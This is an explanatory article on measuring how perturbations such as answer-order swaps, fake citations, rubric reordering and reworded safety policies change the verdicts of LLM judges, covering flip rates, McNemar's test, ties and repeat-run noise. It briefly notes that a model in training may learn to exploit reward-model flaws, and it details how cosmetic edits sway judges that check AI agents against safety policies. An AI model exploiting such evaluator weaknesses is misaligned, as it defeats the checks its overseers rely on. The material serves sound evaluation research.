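# Measuring how far a perturbation moves an AI evaluator

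## What is measured when an AI evaluator is perturbed?

An AI evaluator, or judge, is a model that scores, compares or accepts the outputs of other models. Most judges are large language models (LLMs), and using them this way is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers test a judge by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. The test is easy to run, but its results are harder to express as a number because there are several reasonable formulas, and they sometimes disagree on which of two judges the change affected more.

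### What a judge returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice with the formula E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material under evaluation, C is the context around it (usually a prompt template with instructions), P is the language model that reads the two joined together, and E is the resulting evaluation.

E usually takes one of three forms. A pairwise judge reads a question and two answers and names the better answer; some prompts also allow a tie. A scoring judge reads one answer and returns a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. An accept-or-reject judge returns one of two labels, for example on whether an article supports a given sentence or whether an AI agent kept to a safety policy. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes some practical consequences of this choice. Pairwise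 judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores scale better, but they can miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to drift if someone replaces the judge model.

Judges are used mainly in benchmarks and in training. In benchmarks, they stand in for human raters, who are slow and costly. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, most of them too open-ended for a program to mark, and found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched each other. In training, developers use the scores from a reward model to train other models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes a reward model as typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text. A flaw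 in a benchmark judge distorts a ranking, while a flaw in a reward model can affect how the model under training behaves, because that model may learn to exploit it.

### What a perturbation changes

A perturbation is a controlled change to what the judge reads, made to see whether its verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a test suite that many later studies reuse. The paper represents the original pairwise prompt as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is an instruction, Q is a question, and R₁ and R₂ are two responses. A function g alters the instruction or one of the responses to produce a new prompt, P̂. The test then compares the judge's verdict y on P with its verdict ŷ on P̂.

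Suppose an AI judge compares two answers to the question of which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11. Answer A correctly picks 3.8 and answer B picks 3.11. A tester could change what the judge sees in several ways that leave A correct. The tester could change the answers by attaching an invented textbook citation to B, or change their order by showing B first. The tester could also change the surrounding context by adding a line claiming that 90% of people prefer B, or change the rubric, the list of criteria the judge has to apply, by moving accuracy from first to last while keeping every word.

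Even the rubric edit, which looks the most harmless of the four, can change a score substantially. In their paper on *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judges, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) report that one answer's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10 when the criteria were reordered.

A cue is the piece of content or presentation that a perturbation adds or alters, such as the citation, the position, the claimed majority and the order of the criteria in the examples above. Lukassen and colleagues explain that whether a cue can cause an error depends on which answer it is attached to. If a judge rewards citations, a fake one causes errors only on the worse answer, because on the better answer it favours the correct verdict. If a judge penalises citations, the reverse holds. A test that adds the cue only to worse answers, or only to better ones, can therefore miss a judge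 that reacts to it in the other direction.

The format of the judge also limits which cues can affect it. A reward model that scores each response separately gets no information about order, so swapping two answers cannot affect it. Lukassen and colleagues excluded reward models from their comparison because five of the nine CALM tests they ran alter the order of the responses or refer to them by label.

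### Tests where the verdict should stay, and tests where it should change

In all the examples so far, the evaluator's output should stay the same. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, called this an invariance test and also described a directional test, in which the perturbation should change the output in a known direction. They designed the method for language software in general and tried it on three tasks, including rating the sentiment of text. In an invariance test, replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the rating. In a directional test, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make the rating more positive. Both ideas come from metamorphic testing in software engineering, and both work without an answer key because they compare two outputs instead of checking whether either is correct.

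A judge needs both invariance and directional tests, because a judge that accepted every answer would pass every invariance test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) combines reformatted and paraphrased answers, which should not change the judge's verdict, with answers rewritten to clearly break the rubric, which should. Directional tests are harder to set up for pairwise judges, because damaging the better of two answers may not make it the worse one. For this reason, Hassell and colleagues use directional tests only for scoring and accept-or-reject judges.

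Confusing the two kinds of test reverses the meaning of a result. One of CALM's tests, "fallacy oversight", breaks the reasoning of the better answer. Ye and colleagues scored it like the others, counting an unchanged verdict as robust, and by that standard Claude 3.5 did very well, keeping its verdict on 98.5% of items. But Lukassen and colleagues and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) hold that the edit makes the other answer better, so the judge should change its verdict. On their reading, Claude 3.5 almost always failed to notice the damage.

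### Checking the edit before blaming the judge

An invariance test treats every flipped verdict as an error by the judge, which is fair only if the edit left the correct verdict unchanged.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) give a judge each item under two wordings of the same instruction, for instance "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They report that in an earlier version, which they withdrew after review, one supposedly equivalent wording reversed the meaning of the answer labels. This raised the measured disagreement for every judge, because a judge that followed both instructions perfectly would have given opposite labels. The same version always showed the correct answer first in its pairwise items, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked flawless. CALM's data also puts the correct answer first, and Lukassen and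 colleagues had to shuffle it.

Whether an edit is harmless can also depend on the rubric. Making an answer longer without adding substance is a standard invariance test, but in one audit with MAWILE the planning program left it out. The rubric named depth of response as a criterion, so a change in score might have been legitimate. Ye and colleagues note the opposite risk, that an edit so slight that the answer looks unchanged will reveal nothing.

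Swapping two answers needs little checking because it leaves both unchanged. To check rewrites by a language model, researchers have used human reviewers, other models, or both. For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, annotators marked each edit as valid, invalid or ambiguous. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had three annotators certify that each reworded safety policy kept its meaning. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies five checks to edits that are meant to change the correct answer, and excludes the 25 records that failed from its main conclusions.

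Directional edits can fail unnoticed if no one reviews them. Dev and colleagues asked a model to rewrite 16 transcripts of AI agents so that the agents broke the rules, and human reviewers then had to correct 14 of them. The researchers attributed this mainly to the rewriting model's safety training. Without the review, judges would presumably have lost marks for failing to report violations that the transcripts did not contain.

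Checking the edits with a model scales better, but a pair can fail the check for several reasons. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) began with 500 pairs of answers for each of twelve cues. For nine of the cues, a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was used to judge the edited pairs again, and only those on which it still agreed with the original human preference were kept. Between 291 and 397 pairs per cue remained. A rejected pair may have been one where the edit changed which answer was better, but the cue may also have swayed the checking model, or the model may have disagreed with the human label even before the edit. Two of the cues were short identity statements, such as "I am a woman", placed before an unchanged answer. These can hardly have altered the answer's quality, yet the check removed 173 pairs for gender and 203 for race. The filter therefore seems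 to remove more than faulty edits, and it tilts the test towards items that a strong judge finds easy.

### The paired design and its four counts

Once the edits are sound, the tester sends each item to the judge twice, once as it stands and once with the perturbation. If the item has a known right verdict, there are four possible outcomes:

- right then right: the judge was correct and stayed correct;
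- right then wrong: a harmful flip;
- wrong then right: a helpful flip;
- wrong then wrong: the judge was mistaken both times.

Every item falls under exactly one of these, so the four counts add up to the total number of items. The sum of the first two is the number of items the judge got right before the perturbation, and dividing that sum by the total gives the judge's clean accuracy.

Readers can calculate all four counts for real judges, pooled over cues, from the figures that Zhou and colleagues publish. Of 4,504 items, GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed right on 2,025, went from right to wrong on 1,087, went from wrong to right on 118, and stayed wrong on 1,274. The counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same order, were 3,393, 384, 291 and 436. Even a cue designed to mislead will move some wrong verdicts to the right answer, and with Claude, the stronger judge, this happened about three times for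 every four harmful flips.

Not every test fits the scheme neatly. Without an answer key, a tester can tell only whether two verdicts match, so the four outcomes reduce to two. With numeric scores, someone has to decide how large a change counts; in the MAWILE audit, a one-point shift on the ten-point scale counted as no change. Pairwise judges may also declare a tie, though this is sometimes rare enough to ignore. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, where the prompt offered no tie, the judges declared ties in only 7 of 75,766 verdicts.

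### Two invented judges

An invented example lets us compare the formulas on the same data. Two pairwise judges, S (strong) and W (weak), each read the same 1,000 items. Each item has a better and a worse answer, and the tester knows which is which. The tester adds the cue, such as a fake citation, to the worse answer, so it favours the wrong verdict.

| Before the cue, then with it | Judge S | Judge W |
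|---|---:|---:|
| Right then right | 800 | 480 |
| Right then wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong then right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong then wrong | 80 | 410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy is 90% for S (900 of 1,000) and 57% for W (570 of 1,000). W is only slightly more accurate than random guessing between two answers, which would score about 50%.

In a real test, the tester would have only these counts, but in this example we also know how each judge reaches its verdicts. S guesses on 80 items and W on 180, with even chances of either verdict, so the same prompt sent again might well get the opposite answer. On all other items each judge is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same verdict to the same prompt. Half of the guesses will be correct only on average, but the example treats such expected counts as exact.

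The cue, a fake citation, then makes both judges choose the worse answer on every item where they had been guessing. It also reverses 60 of S's firmly correct verdicts, but none of W's. On 20 items for each judge, where the judge had firmly picked the worse answer, the cue has the opposite effect and moves it towards the better one.

| What the item is | Outcome | Judge S | Judge W |
|---|---|---:|---:|
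| Firm and correct, cue has no effect | right then right | 800 | 480 |
| Firm and correct, cue overturns it | right then wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Guess that landed right | right then wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Firm and wrong, cue corrects it | wrong then right | 20 | 20 |
| Guess that landed wrong | wrong then wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Firm and wrong, cue has no effect | wrong then wrong | 40 | 320 |

Guesses plausibly play a large role in flipped verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues studied judges that return a probability for each answer instead of text, which shows how sure the judge was. Most of their tests mainly flipped verdicts that the judge had been unsure about.

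S is a much better judge than W on clean items, and the cue can overturn firm, correct verdicts from S but not from W. W makes more guesses that the cue can decide, and it is wrong on far more items before the cue is added. Which judge does the cue move more?

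## What do flip rates and consistency scores count?

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed. In the invented example, the fake citation changed 120 of S's 1,000 verdicts (100 harmful flips and 20 helpful ones) and 110 of W's (90 and 20), so the flip rates are 12% and 11%. By this measure, the citation moved S slightly more than W.

Formally, for a test with N items, where yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the verdicts on item i before and after the perturbation:

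flip rate = (number of items where yᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ) / N

consistency = 1 − flip rate

Neither the flip rate nor the consistency score uses the correct answer. A judge that makes the same mistake before and after the perturbation counts as consistent, and a corrected mistake raises the flip rate as much as a new one does.

If the perturbation swaps the order of two answers, y must be the answer the judge chose, not the label it printed. A judge that replies "A" both times has flipped, because after the swap "A" refers to the other answer.

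### From order swaps to other perturbations

Zheng and colleagues measured consistency this way for MT-Bench in 2023. They called GPT-3.5 twice on each first-turn question to get two similar answers, then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0% of pairs and whichever came second on none. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining inconsistent verdicts favoured the second answer more often than the first. They concluded that Claude-v1 had partly been favouring the name "Assistant A".

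Other researchers report the complement of this score, which Gu and colleagues list in their survey as the "conflict rate".

In 2024, CALM applied the same count to many more perturbations. Ye and colleagues call it the robustness rate:

RR = (1/|D|) Σ I(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)

Here D is the test set, and I equals 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 when they differ. This robustness rate is the same measure as consistency. CALM uses it for nine of its twelve tests, including the fake citation and the invented majority. With fake citations, ChatGPT had a robustness rate of 0.662 and Claude 3.5 had 0.865, or flip rates of 33.8% and 13.5%.

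### Which position the judge favours

Of two equally inconsistent judges, one may tend to pick whichever answer comes first, while the other sometimes favours the first position and sometimes the second. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software-development benchmark, and reported two scores to tell these cases apart. Position consistency is the share of valid pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first position, to +1, for one that always picks the second.

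The formula for preference fairness looks complicated. Let p be the number of inconsistent pairs on which the judge favoured the first position, r the number on which it favoured the second, and n the total number of pairs. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and subtract:

raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

The result is then rescaled to run from −1 to +1. The raw score, (r² − p²)/(r + p), simplifies to r − p, so preference fairness is (r − p)/n. Position consistency is 1 − (r + p)/n.

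A reader can combine position consistency and preference fairness to work out how many flips favour each position. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus both had a position consistency of 0.70, but their preference fairness scores were 0.06 and 0.22. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore favoured the second position on about 18% of pairs and the first on about 12%, while Claude-3-Opus favoured the second on about 26% and the first on about 4%.

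The choice of items also affects these scores. GPT-4's consistency was 82% in this study, compared with 65% in the original MT-Bench test. Different model versions may explain part of this difference, but so may the answers being compared. Zheng and colleagues used two answers from the same model, which even humans could not always tell apart. Shi and colleagues compared answers from 30 models with those of one fixed baseline, and found that judges become more consistent as the gap in quality between two answers grows. A flip rate therefore measures a judge only on a particular set of items, and choosing easier pairs can lower it.

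The denominator matters too. Gemini-1.5-flash had the highest position consistency of the 15 judges on DevBench, at 0.92, but it failed to return a usable verdict 96% of the time. Shi and colleagues marked the result as invalid.

### Gross and net movement

The flip rate measures gross movement, meaning all the flips added together. Net movement is the flips in one direction minus the flips in the other. If the direction is from right to wrong, net movement equals the loss of accuracy, because the items that were right both times cancel out:

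loss of accuracy = (harmful flips − helpful flips) / N

S flips on 12% of items, and its accuracy falls 8 points, from 90% to 82%. W flips on 11%, and its accuracy falls 7 points, from 57% to 50%.

Gross and net figures are close here because few of the flips are helpful, but they can be much further apart in real data. In the counts from Zhou and colleagues given earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo flipped on 26.8% of items and lost 21.5 points of accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped on 15.0% but lost only 2.1 points, because helpful flips offset most of its harmful ones.

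The result also depends on which flips the tester subtracts from which. For order swaps, accuracy loss can completely miss a bias that counting by position reveals. If a judge always answers "A" and the better answer comes first in half the pairs, swapping the order turns every right verdict wrong and every wrong verdict right. The flip rate is 100%, but the accuracy loss is zero because the two kinds of flip cancel out. Counting by position instead gives a preference fairness of −1, the most extreme score possible.

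Positional counts can also cancel. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, with 1,200 pairs shown in both orders, and varied whether the article came before or after the summaries.

| Judge and layout | First position both times | Second position both times | Gross | Net |
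|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 1.0 towards second |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 51.3 towards first |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 18.3 towards second |

GPT-OSS-120b has almost no net preference for either position, although nearly a quarter of its verdicts depend on the order. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a strong preference in both layouts, but in opposite directions, because it tends to favour the summary next to the article. Averaging the two layouts would give a net lean of about 16 points towards the first position, which doesn't describe its preference in either layout.

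### McNemar's test

A tester may want to know whether a net shift is larger than chance would produce. The usual tool is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data. If the perturbation had no overall effect on accuracy, harmful and helpful flips should be about equally common. The test statistic measures how far they are from equal:

(harmful flips − helpful flips)² / (harmful flips + helpful flips)

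Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The value is 80²/120, or about 53, for S and 70²/110, or about 45, for W, so chance alone would very rarely produce either shift.

McNemar's test can detect flips that mostly go in one direction, but it does not measure how many verdicts moved. It ignores items whose verdict did not change, so S would still score 53 if its 120 flips had come from a million items instead of a thousand, even though the cue would then have had almost no practical effect. A judge can also flip often and still pass if its flips are balanced. For position, GPT-OSS-120b scores only about 0.5 because 136 pairs flipped in one direction and 148 in the other.

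### What a tie option does to the count

If a judge must pick a winner, it either picks the same one in both orders or reverses itself. If ties are allowed, it may also declare a tie in both orders or in only one. Researchers then have to decide whether moving between a tie and a winner counts as a flip.

Counting switches between a winner and a tie as flips can reverse the conclusion. In the study of news summaries, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27.1% of pairs when the article came first and the prompt required a winner. After Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, full reversals fell to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs the judge chose Equal in one order and a winner in the other. The option therefore cut the flip rate by more than half if only full reversals count, but raised it to 39.2% if switches to or from Equal also count. Full reversals fell in seven of the eight combinations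 of judge and layout, while the broader count rose in six.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the broader count. They code a verdict as 1, 0 or −1 and expect the sign to reverse when the answers swap places. A pair that goes from a tie to a win counts as fully inconsistent, just like one where the winner changes.

A judge counts as consistent when it declares a tie in both orders. Zarei and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary and could then choose Equal on each criterion. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 63.6% of these comparisons, but it named the same winner in both orders on only 8.9%. The other consistent results were repeated ties. A judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless for ranking, so the researchers report the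 share of consistent winners separately.

Adding an option can change how a model chooses between the existing ones, even if the model almost never picks the new option. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose Equal on just one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet adding that option raised its flip rate from 53.2% to 69.8%.

Some scoring rules create ties. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both presentation orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. This keeps order effects from deciding a ranking, but the results no longer distinguish a judge that rated the answers equal from one whose verdict changed with the order.

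### Splitting flips by what changed

When a verdict has three possible values, the kind of change can matter more than the number of changes. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that look for social bias in text. Each of their 3,822 items pairs a question about two named people, such as which of two employees lacked stamina, with a model's written response. The judge decides whether the response supports the first person, the second, or neither. The researchers added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, separately and together, and compared each judge's verdicts with those it gave on the clean text.

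They divided the flips into three groups. Bias is "fabricated" when the verdict changes from neither person to one of them, and "erased" when it changes from one of them to neither. In a reversal, the verdict moves from one person to the other. The table combines the results for all three kinds of noise, at the level the researchers considered closest to real user text. The reversal figures are approximate and are calculated from the published flip rates.

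| Judge | Flip rate | Fabricated | Erased | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 288 | 0 | about 182 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 178 | 19 | about 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 28 | 38 | about 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.8% | 36 | 22 | about 11 |

For Llama, the noise raised the share of responses labelled as biased by 7.5 percentage points. The reversals, almost 5% of all items, do not affect that share, so comparing totals before and after would miss them. Llama also had biased verdicts that the noise could have erased, since about 45% of its clean verdicts named one of the two people.

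Ryu and colleagues compared fabricated and erased verdicts with a two-sided binomial test, which works like an exact version of McNemar's test. The imbalance was significant for Llama and Qwen3, but not for Gemma or GPT-5.4. The test assumes independent items, but these came from only 42 questions with different names filled in, so the researchers repeated the comparison by question. Llama fabricated more bias than it erased on 41 of the 42, with one tie, so a few odd questions cannot explain its imbalance.

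"Fabricated" is a strong word for what they measured, because they did not check whether the clean verdicts were right or whether the person named was the one a stereotype would target. The noise also garbled people's names, so some of the reversals may have come from a judge matching a misspelled name to the wrong person.

### Similar flip rates, different losses

Two models can have the same flip rate but lose different amounts of accuracy. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, tested four small models as classifiers, not judges. The models answered medical questions and labelled the stance of tweets about vaccines. The perturbation added a false health claim to the prompt, with a warning that evidence did not support it. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen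 lost 6.0 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.0.

Zhao and Yang explain that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more correct answers, while Qwen more often moved from one wrong answer to another. Each question had three or four options, so an answer can be wrong both times and still count as a flip. But they do not publish the counts, and other explanations fit. Each model answered 300 questions, so Qwen had about 58 flips and a net loss of 18 correct answers. That could mean 20 harmful flips, 2 helpful ones and 36 moves between wrong answers, or 38 harmful flips, 20 helpful ones and no moves between wrong answers. The gap between the two models is also only six questions. The example is a reason to be careful with flip rates, but the data are too limited to establish how these two models differ.

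### Scoring bias on pairs that should tie

Another way to keep the direction is to use pairs for which the right verdict is a tie. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, built such pairs for several cues. In the style test, for example, both answers have the same content, but one uses markdown and the other is plain prose. The signed bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue minus the share for the answer without it, so it runs from −1 to +1. Computing it doesn't require an earlier verdict for comparison, because any consistent preference counts as bias.

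The sign shows differences that a flip rate would miss. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer answer (a score of +0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter (−0.12). Style had a larger effect on most judges, with scores of +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

A score near zero can still mean either that the judge declared ties, as it should, or that it preferred each kind of answer about equally often. GPT-4o seems closer to the second case. On a subset of 30 style pairs, it chose the markdown version 53% of the time, and its score would be much higher if the remaining verdicts had been ties.

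The score also depends on how hard the tie is to recognise. Soumik tested all five judges on pairs of identical answers, found position scores of no more than 0.04, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. But Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that judges always declared a tie on identical answers, even when they showed strong position bias on similar ones. The flip rates of up to 53% on news summaries, from a study published in November 2026, suggest that position bias persists when the answers are close but not the same.

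### What a flip rate can establish without an answer key

An unsigned flip rate can show that a judge makes errors even if nobody knows the right answers. As Zarei and colleagues point out, changing the order cannot change which summary is better, so a judge that picks a different winner after the swap must be wrong at least once. If one summary in every pair is better and the judge has to choose, each flip includes exactly one wrong verdict. The error rate, averaged over both orders, is therefore at least half the flip rate. By this reasoning, at least 26.6% of DeepSeek-V3.1's forced choices with the article first were wrong.

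The true error rate can be far higher than the minimum implied by the flip rate. For S, the flip rate of 12% implies an average error rate of at least 6%, and the actual rate is 14%. For W, the minimum is 5.5%, but the actual rate is 46.5%, because most of W's mistakes are the same before and after the cue. Improving consistency does not necessarily reduce such mistakes. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three sample judgments to the prompt, but they warned that this might not make it more accurate and kept the original prompt as their default.

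Across a wide range of judges, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested thirteen models and found that order-swap scores ranked them much as two labelled benchmarks did, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. A label-free test is therefore a reasonable first screen, but it is less reliable for choosing between two particular judges. W, for example, has a slightly lower flip rate than S, although its clean accuracy is 33 points lower. The flip rate also includes any verdicts that would have changed if the tester had sent the same prompt again.

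## How much would the verdict change with no perturbation at all?

The repeat flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when a tester sends the same prompt twice. A flip rate of 12% under a perturbation means much less if 10% of the verdicts would have changed anyway.

### Why identical prompts give different verdicts

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. At temperature zero it takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

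Even with no perturbation, an AI evaluator often doesn't give the same verdict twice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists three likely reasons. First, computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Second, some models are a "mixture of experts", which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones it uses. Third, providers spread requests over different versions of their hardware. Ayyagari measured the effect of this randomness but not its causes, so these explanations remain hypotheses.

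Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But most judges write an explanation before their verdict, and one different word near the start can lead to a different explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found some evidence for this by sending judges the same prompts twice. Perplexity's Decider, a model adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. On 439 user questions, Decider repeated 100.0% of its verdicts, while Qwen, at temperature zero, changed 8.9%. Decider's extra training may explain part of the gap.

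Three of the five 2026 LLM judges in that study do not accept a temperature setting, yet one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed only 1.8% of its verdicts on the user questions. The rate also depends on the items. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on the user questions, but only 0.8% on maths and science questions where one answer was much more clearly written.

### How often verdicts change

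In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of trials differed from the most common verdict on their question. The rate was only 2.9% on the 14 most stable questions, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. In the most extreme case, the most common verdict won 44% of the trials. Lowering the temperature to zero cut the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

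These figures count trials that disagree with the majority, whereas a repeat flip rate counts pairs of trials that disagree with each other. If 20% of trials go against the majority, two trials picked at random will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the repeat flip rate is higher. But Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the changes. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's trials split evenly even at temperature zero, as they would if it always picked the first answer.

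Yagubyan also calculated how many trials a majority vote needs. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Three trials raised this to 90% and eleven to 95%. The 15 unstable questions needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 trials were not enough for 95%.

Ayyagari measured repeat flips at temperature zero with the answers in a fixed order. Four judges each compared answers from ten models with those of a reference model, making every comparison ten times. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the repeat flip rate is the average share of those pairs that disagree. The table gives the results for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. For the Claude judges, the share of items that waver is calculated from the other two columns.

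| Judge | Repeat flip rate | Items that ever waver | Flip rate on those items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 37.8% |

The highest repeat flip rate is about 40 times the lowest. The range was similar on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where Haiku changed 0.24% of its verdicts and Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.71%.

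Almost all of this range comes from how often a judge's verdicts on the same item differ between runs, because when they do differ, they split about as evenly for one judge as for another. If nine of ten runs agree, the flip rate on that item is 20%, and if the runs split five to five, it is 56%. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 41%, close to the average for each of the four judges. Both measures depend on the number of runs, since each extra run is another chance for a different verdict, so they are comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

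Some of the 40-fold range might come from caching, in which the cloud platform stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt arrives again. Ayyagari did not prevent this. The platform cannot have cached every reply, because even Haiku's verdicts sometimes changed, but partial caching would lower the measured rates, perhaps more for some judges than for others.

Much of the noise averages out in a ranking. Gemini's top five models were the same in all ten runs, although Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. The noise does not average out of a flip rate, because a flip rate counts every changed verdict, including changes in opposite directions that would cancel out in an average.

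### Subtracting the noise

The usual correction is to subtract the flips that repetition alone would produce:

excess flip rate = flip rate under perturbation − repeat flip rate

Weng and colleagues used this measure to test judges of AI agents. Each judge reads a written safety policy and a record of what an agent did, then decides whether the agent acted safely. The researchers kept the record unchanged and reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, swapping phrases for equivalents (such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moving the exceptions from individual rules to a section at the front.

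The three annotators checked six properties of each rewrite, including its strictness, scope, exceptions and burden of proof, and certified it only if they all agreed that all six were unchanged. They certified 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest with new ones until those passed. To measure the repeat flip rate, the researchers sent each original prompt three times at temperature zero and compared the three pairs of verdicts.

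GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 records from the ASSEBench and R-Judge benchmarks, and the other judges covered 200 to 245. The last four columns show the excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Repeat flip rate | Sentence structure | Wording | Exceptions moved | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
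| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The correction reverses which judge looks more stable. Before subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini changes its verdict on about 7.9% of items and Claude Haiku on 4.3%. After subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini has the lower figure.

The overall excess is statistically significant for Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, but only Gemini's exceeds 5 points, the threshold for practical importance that Weng and colleagues set in advance. Their headline figure of up to 9.1% applies only to DeepSeek, and only to rewrites that move the exceptions. Gemini's excess for sentence structure is higher, at 10.4 points, but Gemini also returned many replies that the researchers could not read. Counting those as flips would raise its overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

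The results also depend on the policy. When the researchers repeated the test with a second safety policy, the overall excess ranged from 0.5 to 6.1 points, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess of the four original judges to the largest.

For a directional test, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and all but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges therefore respond to what the policy requires. In the paper's figures, their reaction to real changes is several times stronger than their reaction to cosmetic ones, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the two are comparable in strength.

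### Flips on clear-cut cases

Some of these flips might be reasonable if the cases were ambiguous. ASSEBench gives each record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a record clear if the labels matched and ambiguous if they differed, and sampled 150 of each. They found that under certified rewrites, between 18% and 43% of a judge's flips happened on clear records.

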